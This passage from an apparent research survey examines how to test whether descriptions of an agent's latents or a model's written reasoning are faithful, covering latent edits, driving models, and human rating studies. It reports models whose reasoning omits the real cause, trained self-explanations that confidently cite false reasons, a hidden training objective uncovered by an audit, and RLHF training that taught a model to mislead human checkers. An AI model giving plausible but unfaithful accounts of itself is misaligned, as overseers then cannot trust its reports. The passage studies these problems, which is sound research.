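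Even a perfectly accurate list of what the grid agent's latent contains would not explain the agent's step, because the step also depends on the policy. At a battery level of 60, for example, the latent contains the number 60, but the rule that the agent turns back below 20 may exist only in the policy network's weights. A describer that sees a single latent could then report the battery level correctly but be unable to determine that a lower level would change the action. Karvonen and colleagues consider this a possible reason for their result. Another is that the connection is in the latents but current tools fail to report it.

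The result can be reconciled with the audit described earlier, in which a natural language autoencoder helped uncover a hidden objective. That objective came from special training, and the descriptions revealed it by mentioning something that was not in the conversation. In the ordinary cases, the cause is already in the prompt, and it is difficult to tell which part of the prompt had the effect.

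People often defend such tools on the grounds that they suggest causes for investigators to test. Karvonen and colleagues checked this with four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with the help of descriptions. They told two older Claude models about each behaviour, but not its cause, and asked for five guesses at the cause. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. One of the four was the planned rhyme "rabbit", which earlier work had reported for another Claude model, so the older models may have known about it. The results for the other three suggest that a describer could also produce a correct cause by guessing from the behaviour.

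### Reasons that a model writes for itself

Karvonen and colleagues also ran their procedure on Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The model had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, so the reasoning had left out the most important factor, the show's position. Popularity may still have mattered, but testing that would take a different edit, such as putting an obscure show at the top.

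The researchers then used their experiments as training data. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. On new investigations, both scored within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversation. Both models also improved on hint tests, which were not part of the training.

Training did not appear to give the models access to their own internals. After training on the same data about Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and Qwen predicted Llama's equally well. Another team had found an advantage for self-prediction in a hint test with the same two models, so the question remains open.

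Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. In one hint test, users described a personal dispute and added their own opinion of who was at fault. The test included 150 cases where the opinion had changed the model's verdict and 150 where it had not. Before training, Qwen3-8B hardly ever cited the user's opinion as a reason. After training, it did so in 84 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered, but also in 82 per cent of the cases where it had not. Only about 126 of its 249 citations were correct, a precision of 51 per cent. A test that checked only for unmentioned hints would have shown a large improvement and missed the false citations.

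The larger model learned to be somewhat selective, citing the opinion in 61 per cent of the cases where it had mattered and 31 per cent of the others. On the new investigations, however, the trained models' explanations helped only weaker readers and misled the strongest, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

Having a language model grade the explanations directly proved unreliable. Untrained models often wrote longer explanations with more separate guesses, which can inflate any score based on recall.

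### Changing a word in the description

An investigator can also alter a reason in the text itself and carry the change back into the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in one set of descriptions and "rewarded" to "penalised" in another. If R(d) is the latent rebuilt from the original text and R(d*) the one rebuilt from the edited text, the difference is Δ = R(d*) − R(d), and the model continues from

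z* = z + α‖z‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The formula scales the difference to a chosen length, regardless of how much the edit changed the rebuilt latent. When α is 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the latent. At that strength and above, the couplet no longer ended in "rabbit", but fewer than 80 per cent of the lines ended in "mouse" or "house" because some broke down partway.

Because of the rescaling, a successful edit shows only that the direction affects the model's output, not that the original word accounted for much of the latent. Replacing the latent with the one rebuilt from the edited text is a stricter test because it involves no rescaling. This replacement had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6. On the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse" when the researchers used the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The failure on Opus may therefore be due to the choice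 of layer.

The "penalised" edit is the stronger evidence that the model acts on what the description reports, because it does not name the answer the model then gives. Edits to the instructions also support this. Without the formula that rewarded even numbers, the model always gave an odd number, as the user had asked. Larger rewards made even numbers more common.

However, anything that made the model ignore the formula and simply follow the user's request would also have led to more odd numbers, so the edit's effect has another possible explanation. A better test would have the user ask for any whole number, so that only the formula favoured even ones.

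Neither experiment tested what the descriptions omitted. An investigator could do so by training a reconstructor for the grid agent, adding "its battery is at 10" to description A, and using the reconstructor to make the corresponding change to the latent. If the agent then turned back to its charger, description A would have omitted something that affects the agent's behavior.

### Driving policies that write before they act

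Vision-language-action models control robots or vehicles from camera images and instructions, and some write out their reasoning before they act. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) studied one such model for driving in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* The model first describes the scene, then justifies what it will do and names a manoeuvre such as "lane keeping". Finally, it outputs 24 points that mark the car's path over the next six seconds.

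They distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. The reasoning is mechanistically faithful if the action comes about only through the text. If someone overwrites the manoeuvre "lane keeping" with "turn right", the path must turn right, even if the image suggests driving straight on. For this last step of the reasoning, the condition is

p(a | do(m = m′), o) = p(a | m′)

where o is the image, m the manoeuvre the model wrote, m′ the one the investigator puts in its place, and a the path. The term "do" means that the investigator sets the value directly. The right-hand side does not contain o, so the image must have no influence on the path except through the text.

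Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the image, the text and the path agree. Foutter and colleagues check for consistency between image and scene description, scene description and justification, justification and manoeuvre, manoeuvre and path, and justification and path. The reasoning passes only if all five pairs are consistent. They prove that mechanistically faithful reasoning always passes if the judge is perfect. Reasoning that passes may still not be mechanistically faithful, because a model could compute its path directly from the image and separately write text that matches it. In the grid world, D would pass this kind of check, since there is lava on the right and the agent moves away from it.

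Foutter and colleagues use overwriting to define mechanistic faithfulness but report no results from such a test. One method they compared used something close to it during training, rewarding the model when its path was more probable after its own reasoning than after reasoning taken from a different manoeuvre. With this method, 43.9 per cent of outputs were fully consistent, hardly more than the 43.4 per cent achieved by rewarding accurate paths alone.

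Overwriting a report would test whether it affects what the agent does, which is slightly different from whether it is true. A driving model could decide to brake for a cyclist and then write an accurate account of that decision. Overwriting the account would not change the car's path, even though the account was correct. The same holds for text written by a separate describer, because the agent does not read it.

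The researchers' own method trained a critic called Pinocchio to judge the five pairs, and rewarded the driving model for consistency as well as accuracy. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, 61.4 per cent of the model's outputs were fully consistent, compared with 57.5 per cent for the best alternative. Its average path error was about 4 per cent higher than with training on accuracy alone. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both labelled the critic's training data and scored the final outputs, so part of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases. However, in a check of 100 examples, Gemini's judgements matched the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the pair.

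The researchers also altered the scenes themselves. They took 66 of them, used Gemini to paint a hazard such as a fire or a fallen cyclist into each, and compared the model's output before and after. Gemini judged whether the reasoning identified the hazard, whether the path responded sensibly, and whether the two fitted together:

| Model | Reasoning responds | Path responds | Both fit the hazard and each other |
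|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for consistency | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained for accurate paths only | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, a published driving model | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The last column amounts to about five scenes for the consistency-trained model and three for each of the others. Foutter and colleagues report a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo, but a difference of two scenes could easily be due to chance.

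The table also gives a rough measure of omissions. The consistency-trained model's path responded to the hazard in 21 scenes, but its reasoning did so in only 12, so in at least nine scenes the car reacted to a hazard that the text did not properly identify. The opposite error also occurred. In one scene with a painted-in cyclist, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield, but its path did not slow down.

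Adding a hazard tests whether a model responds to something new, while removing what the description cites tests a reason the model has already given. If the model changes lanes and the description cites a fallen tree as the reason, the model should stay in its lane once the tree is gone. This test is easier in a simulated maze than in a photograph, because the investigator can delete any object and rerun the episode as often as needed. To measure recall fairly, the investigator should choose the other alterations before reading any descriptions, so that the choice does not depend on what the descriptions mention.

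## What human ratings measure, and why they favour fluent confabulation

The simplest way to evaluate a description is to ask people about it. Researchers show them an agent in action with one or more explanations, and ask which is clearer, more convincing or more helpful. Much of the work on explaining game-playing agents in words has relied on such ratings. However, raters see only the scene and the text, not the agent's internal state, so they judge whether a description fits the scene. A description that faithfully reports an agent's mistaken belief will not fit the scene.

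### Ninety ordinary states and ten mistaken ones

Suppose an investigator takes 100 states from the grid agent's episodes. In 90 of them, the door is where the agent expects it to be. In the other 10, the door has moved without the agent seeing it, and the latent still holds the old position. One describer takes the door's real position from a picture of the board and presents it as the agent's expectation. Another reads the latent and always reports it correctly. Raters see the whole board and approve of a description if it matches what they see.

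| Describer | Looks right to raters | Reports the latent correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Captions the board | 100 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Reads the latent | 90 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The describers agree in 90 states, and raters always prefer the caption in the other 10. The captioning describer misreports the latent in exactly those 10 states, where the agent is mistaken, and these are often the ones an investigator most wants to find. If raters choose at random between identical texts, this describer still gets 45 + 10 = 55 of the 100 votes, which makes it look slightly better than the other.

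Recruiting more raters would not help, because they all make the same error for the same reason. A larger sample cancels out random errors, but here it would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Showing raters what the agent has seen instead of the whole board might help, because they could then work out where it last saw the door. But no view of the game would show them whether the lava affected the agent's choice, so description D, "it steps left to keep away from the lava", would still look convincing.

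### Explanations borrowed from human players

Early work on explaining agents in everyday language accepted this limitation openly. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) aimed to explain an agent's moves as if a person had made them, and wrote that the explanations need not reflect how the agent really decides. The agent played Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river full of floating logs. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud while playing, and built a grammar that could produce similar comments for any situation. They then trained a translation network to produce these comments from a move and the board before and after it, without any information from inside the agent.

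The researchers then showed 53 people three robots that fetched food in a redesigned version of the game and acted identically. One gave generated reasons for its moves, one only announced them ("I will move right"), and one displayed numerical values. Participants ranked the robots by how satisfying the explanations were, and the robot that gave reasons came first most often. One participant said the reasons let them "get into" its mind, and another said it felt like a friend. But the reasons came from a model of what human players tend to say about such boards, so they could match the robot's own reasons only by coincidence.

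In a larger study, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, collected over 2,000 explained moves from 60 players. The game paused after each move so that the player could give a reason aloud. Another 128 people then watched videos of five moves. Each video came with a generated reason, a random one from the players' comments, and the one that three researchers had agreed was the best of those comments. Participants rated how far they agreed with four statements about each reason:

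- it made them confident in the character's ability to perform its task;
- it looked as if a human had made it;
- it adequately justified the action;
- it helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did.

The generated reasons did better than the random ones on all four statements, though worse than the best human ones. The last statement did not test faithfulness, although it sounds as if it did. Human players made the moves in the videos and the network produced reasons for them afterwards, so there was no agent whose reasons it could have reported. Participants could still answer because they were judging whether the reason made sense of the move.

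The first statement creates a different problem when an agent is about to make a mistake, because a faithful description should then lower people's confidence in the agent. If a rater can see that the door is on the right, Description A ("it expects the door on the left and is heading there") shows them that the agent is wrong. An invented reason that makes the step look sensible would score higher.

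*Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) bases its explanations on the agent's own processing. The agent, HEX-RL, plays text adventures, so it processes language. It stores what it learns about the game as a graph of facts, such as "egg is in nest". Its explanations list the facts that received the most weight when the network chose an action. These weights are better evidence of why the agent acted than a comment from another player, although a large weight does not prove that a fact changed the choice.

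The raters could not see those weights. Peng and colleagues asked 40 people, most of them unfamiliar with the games, to compare the graph-based explanations with others that quoted heavily weighted words from the game's text. For each pair, participants chose which explanation made them more confident that the agent had chosen correctly, which showed more human-like thinking, and which better helped them understand the choice. They preferred the graph-based explanations on all three questions. However, the answers to the three questions were strongly correlated (0.67 to 0.89), which suggests that people were mostly giving the same general impression each time.

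### Detail, coherence and familiar reasons

Detail is one of several features that can improve that impression without making a text more faithful. Ehsan and colleagues compared two versions of their Frogger generator, one that received only the seven-by-seven squares around the frog and one that received the whole board. They had found that a reinforcement-learning agent could learn to play well with only a limited window. If an explanation of such an agent mentions a truck at the far edge of the board, it describes something the agent never saw.

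Raters nevertheless preferred the explanations based on the whole board. They chose them by 48 to 15 as making them more confident in the agent, by 46 to 17 as what they would want from a robot that had made a mistake, and by 45 to 18 for a robot that had done something unexpected. Many said that these explanations were more detailed and showed more planning. The researchers also trained the two versions differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra detail. But raters did not penalise information from outside the agent's window, and they had no way of knowing that they should. In the study with the three robots, however, some people preferred the one that only announced its moves because the one that gave reasons "talks too much".

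Coherence also affects ratings. Most of HEX-RL's raters chose the explanations based on the graph, which sounded more robotic than the quoted words but were easier to follow. Some preferred the quoted words because they sounded natural, but also found that they were often incoherent. In the Frogger study, badly worded reasons lowered confidence, although good wording alone was not enough to raise it. A modern language model produces coherent prose about almost anything, so a describer gets this advantage whether or not it has read the latent.

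Raters also like reasons that they themselves might have given. Some of the Frogger participants wrote that they judged an explanation by asking whether they would have had the same reasons. Peng and colleagues found experimental evidence of a similar preference. To explain a long sequence of moves, their system picks out the steps on which later success depends, such as taking an egg in order to open it later. They first selected these steps using statistics from the agent's own games. They then used a language model trained on transcripts of human players to keep only the steps a person would be likely to take. The 30 raters found the filtered explanations more understandable and had more confidence in the agent. The filter may have helped by removing irrelevant steps, but it selected steps based on human habits and had no access to the agent's network.

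The reasons people give are an unreliable standard even for explanations of human behaviour. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. If such explanations come from general beliefs, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, an observer who knows only the situation would give much the same ones.

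Ehsan and colleagues start from a similar observation, and add that other people still accept such reasons as some insight into a person's mind. When a describer is trained on players' comments, those comments may not give the players' real reasons. Even if they do, the agent may have learned to play in a very different way. Raters are still likely to find the describer's explanations convincing, because they share the players' beliefs about what makes a good reason.

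### Preference and prediction in a search-and-rescue game

To find out whether people prefer explanations that inform them, researchers need a separate measure of how informative the explanations are. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, had one because they had written the agents' rules. In their main game, a medic and an engineer move through 20 rooms, where rubble may hide victims. The engineer clears rubble and the medic rescues victims. Under the "rescue" rules, the agents do this as soon as they find rubble or a victim. Under the "search" rules, they explore every room first. Under the "fixed" rules, they ignore everything and follow a set route.

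The researchers explained single moves without reading any latent. They first fitted a decision tree to an agent's behaviour. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a certain room contains rubble. They then gave a language model the tests that led to the move and asked for an explanation in ordinary prose. They call this method Path, and compared it with three alternatives:

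- State: the language model sees examples of the agent's observations and actions instead of the tests.
- Template: fixed sentence patterns list the tests, without a language model.
- Human: an expert writes the explanation.

Without the tests, the language model tended to describe the agents as trying to rescue people. An expert checked 20 explanations of moves that searching agents had made but that would also make sense under the "rescue" rules. Path identified the agents' strategy in 90 per cent of these cases. State never did, and neither did a version that gave the language model no information about the agent's behaviour beyond the present situation and move. For agents on a fixed route, State identified the strategy in 5 per cent of cases but predicted the next move in 65 per cent, because the language model picked up the regular pattern of moves without identifying the reason for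 it.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the method in Pacman and in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent has to reach a particular object, but only a language model ranked those explanations. The 29 human participants, mainly university students, saw only the search-and-rescue game. In one task, they watched an animation of an agent's moves and predicted the next one, first without an explanation and then with one. In the other, they rated on a five-point scale which of two explanations of a move was more helpful for understanding it. The animation in this second task also showed what the agent did after the move. In both tasks, participants had to point out any errors they noticed.

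| Path compared with | Predicting the next move | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| State | Path better | no significant difference |
| Template | Path better | Path preferred |
| Human | no significant difference | Human preferred |
| No explanation | Path better | not tested |

Path raised the odds of a correct prediction in three comparisons, by factors of about 4, 14 and 18. The paper's main text and appendix differ on which factor belongs to which comparison, but both report all three differences as significant.

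Participants predicted the agent much better with Path explanations than with State explanations, yet over 81 comparisons they showed almost no preference for Path. In interviews, some said they had noticed that a State explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but had still liked it as much or more, because it could have been right for an agent with a different strategy. They were judging whether the explanation was possible, even though they had seen moves that were evidence against it.

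Participants also preferred the expert's explanations to Path, although the expert's did not lead to significantly better predictions. This preference may not be stable. In an earlier study by the same group, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), 32 participants chose the more helpful of two explanations and showed no preference for the human ones. The later study used a five-point scale instead, and this or the different sample may explain the change.

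### Errors that raters did not notice

The explanations contained false statements and faulty reasoning, which Zhang and colleagues call hallucinations. These errors made no significant difference to participants' predictions in any comparison. They were also mostly unrelated to how helpful people found an explanation, except in the comparison with Template, where Path's advantage in helpfulness was smaller when its explanation contained an error.

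Whether participants reported an error was not significantly related to whether the explanation contained one. They even reported errors in Template and Human explanations, which had none. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations, which their data suggest but don't establish. The estimated odds of reporting an error were 1.6 times as high when there was one, but the standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.3 to 10. Participants might therefore have been quite good at noticing errors, or worse than chance.

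The same caution applies to predictions. In the comparison between Path and no explanation, the results are compatible with hallucinations either halving or doubling the odds of a correct prediction. What an explanation gets wrong also matters. Misstating the agent's goal would probably do more damage than a false statement about a distant room, which may do no harm if the rest of the text identifies the goal correctly. Similarly, the wrong battery level in description A would not stop a reader from predicting the step to the left.

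### Plausible explanations and altered questions

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) compared ratings of language models' explanations with predictions of the models' answers in altered cases. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. It said yes, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said that pork belly is not hard to find there. The explanation was coherent and its background information was accurate, but it misled readers about the model.

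GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each explained their answers in two ways, by reasoning before the answer and by justifying it afterwards. Language models then wrote related questions, and people judged what answer to them, if any, each explanation implied. An explanation's precision is the share of these implied answers that matched the model's actual answers. Precision averaged about 80 per cent on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50. People also rated the explanations' plausibility, meaning how factually correct and logically coherent they were.

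Chen and colleagues tested whether more plausible explanations were also more precise by calculating the correlation between plausibility and precision across the four explanations of each question, then averaging the results. The average correlation was 0.012, or 0.021 using ranks. Raters agreed to some extent on which explanations were plausible, with their judgements correlating at about 0.38, but plausibility was almost unrelated to whether an explanation led to correct predictions.

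Measurement noise can hide a real correlation. By the usual formula, it multiplies the true correlation by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. If both reliabilities were 0.38, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.19, far above what Chen and colleagues found. A more serious limitation is that all four explanations came from capable models and may have differed little in quality. Ratings might still separate reasonable explanations from absurd ones. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent, and raters might well have marked those explanations down too.

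In Hong and Roth's 2026 study, human readers became much more confident when given explanations but hardly more accurate. This supports the same conclusion, although the study measured confidence rather than plausibility.

### When approval becomes the reward

If developers train a describer on ratings, they turn this bias into an objective. Return to the 100 states and suppose that, in the 10 where the agent is mistaken, the describer reports the latent with probability p and captions the board otherwise. Raters give 1 for a description that matches the board and 0 for one that does not. The average reward is

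0.9 + 0.1(1 − p) = 1 − 0.1p

which is highest when p = 0. Every bit of faithfulness in the mistaken states costs reward, and none is gained in the other 90. A describer that starts out perfectly faithful would therefore learn to caption the board, and its average rating would rise from 0.9 to 1 as it did so.

Developers could add a second reward for agreement with a probe that reads the door's expected position from the latent. In the mistaken states, the caption scores one point higher than the faithful description on the human rating, but one point lower on the probe reward. The describer would therefore become faithful only if the probe reward had more weight than the rating, and then only about the door, so it could still invent a role for the lava. Developers could instead reward reconstruction of the latent. The share of true claims can fall during that training, but the reward at least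 depends on the latent.

Developers often train language models on human preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Chen and colleagues warn that such training may not make explanations more informative, because plausibility and precision were unrelated in their results, but they did not train a model to test this. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used the method to train a model that answers questions about long passages. After the training, people who had only a few minutes to check an answer approved more of the model's answers, including more of its wrong ones, although it was not correct more often.

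These raters could in principle have found the correct answer in the passage. Someone rating descriptions of an agent can't check them this way, because they can't see the latent. The effect could therefore be stronger for describers, but this is still a prediction, because Wen and colleagues studied answers to questions, not descriptions of latents.

### What ratings are good for

Human ratings are useful because a faithful description still has to be readable and relevant, and people are well placed to judge both. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the Template explanations contained no false statements, but a single one could list dozens of tests, most of them about rooms without rubble. Participants preferred Path and also predicted the agent better with it, so their preference was sensible. Raters can also catch mistakes about the visible scene. One Frogger participant reported very low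 confidence in explanations that referred to an object that was not there.

Zhang and colleagues offer a broader defence, arguing that an explanation needs to be only faithful enough for its purpose, in the way that people's ideas about their pets help them anticipate what the animals will do. This is reasonable for someone who works beside a robot in familiar conditions. It is weaker when the purpose is to find where an agent is mistaken, because a description can be adequate in every other case and still fail in the ones that matter.

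Ratings may be more informative when raters have tested an explanation themselves. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, using an agent that had learned to reach a goal from images of a grid. They trained extra networks alongside the agent to estimate how strongly the goal and the dangerous objects influenced it in each state. A template turned these estimates into explanations, such as that one route passes near dangerous blue obstacles and the other "feels safer".

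The 81 participants had to predict which way the agent would go in three episodes. In the first, the experimenters decided which objects were dangerous only after each participant had guessed, so that the guess was always wrong. Participants then learned the right answer and, except in a control group, saw one of three kinds of explanation. Their later predictions and their comments gave these results:

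| Explanation | Both later predictions correct | Found the explanation useful |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of goal and dangers, in words | 86% | 81% |
| Average expected reward of each route | 67% | 48% |
| Map of the agent's expected rewards | 63% | 32% |
| None | 55% | not applicable |

The order is the same in both columns, and 89 per cent of the people who found their explanation useful got both predictions right. In the search-and-rescue game, by contrast, preference and prediction did not match. For predictions, however, the only statistically significant difference was between explanations in words and no explanation. People who have just predicted correctly may also think better of whatever they read. The experiment had no group that rated explanations without making predictions, so it can't show that predicting improved anyone's judgement.

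Showing raters what happens next is probably not enough, since participants in the search-and-rescue game saw the agents' later moves when they compared explanations. The 100 states illustrate why it can help only a little. Suppose that in 6 of the 10 mistaken states, the door's expected and real positions call for different steps. A rater who sees the agent step left can then tell that it was not heading for a door on the right. In the other 4, the door has only moved further away in the same direction, so the agent's step fits both descriptions and the caption still looks better. The caption would then look right in 94 states and the faithful description in 96. A describer that invents a suitable reason for every step, like the lava in D, could look right in all 100.

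Showing raters the results of latent edits, such as one that removes the lava, could expose such a describer, but none of these studies tried this. An experiment could assign raters at random to three groups. The first would see only the board and the descriptions, and the second would also see the agent's next step. The third would use each description to predict what the agent does after an edit, then learn the result before giving their ratings. If predictions and edits improve people's judgement, then in the 10 mistaken states the third group should choose the caption much less often than the first.
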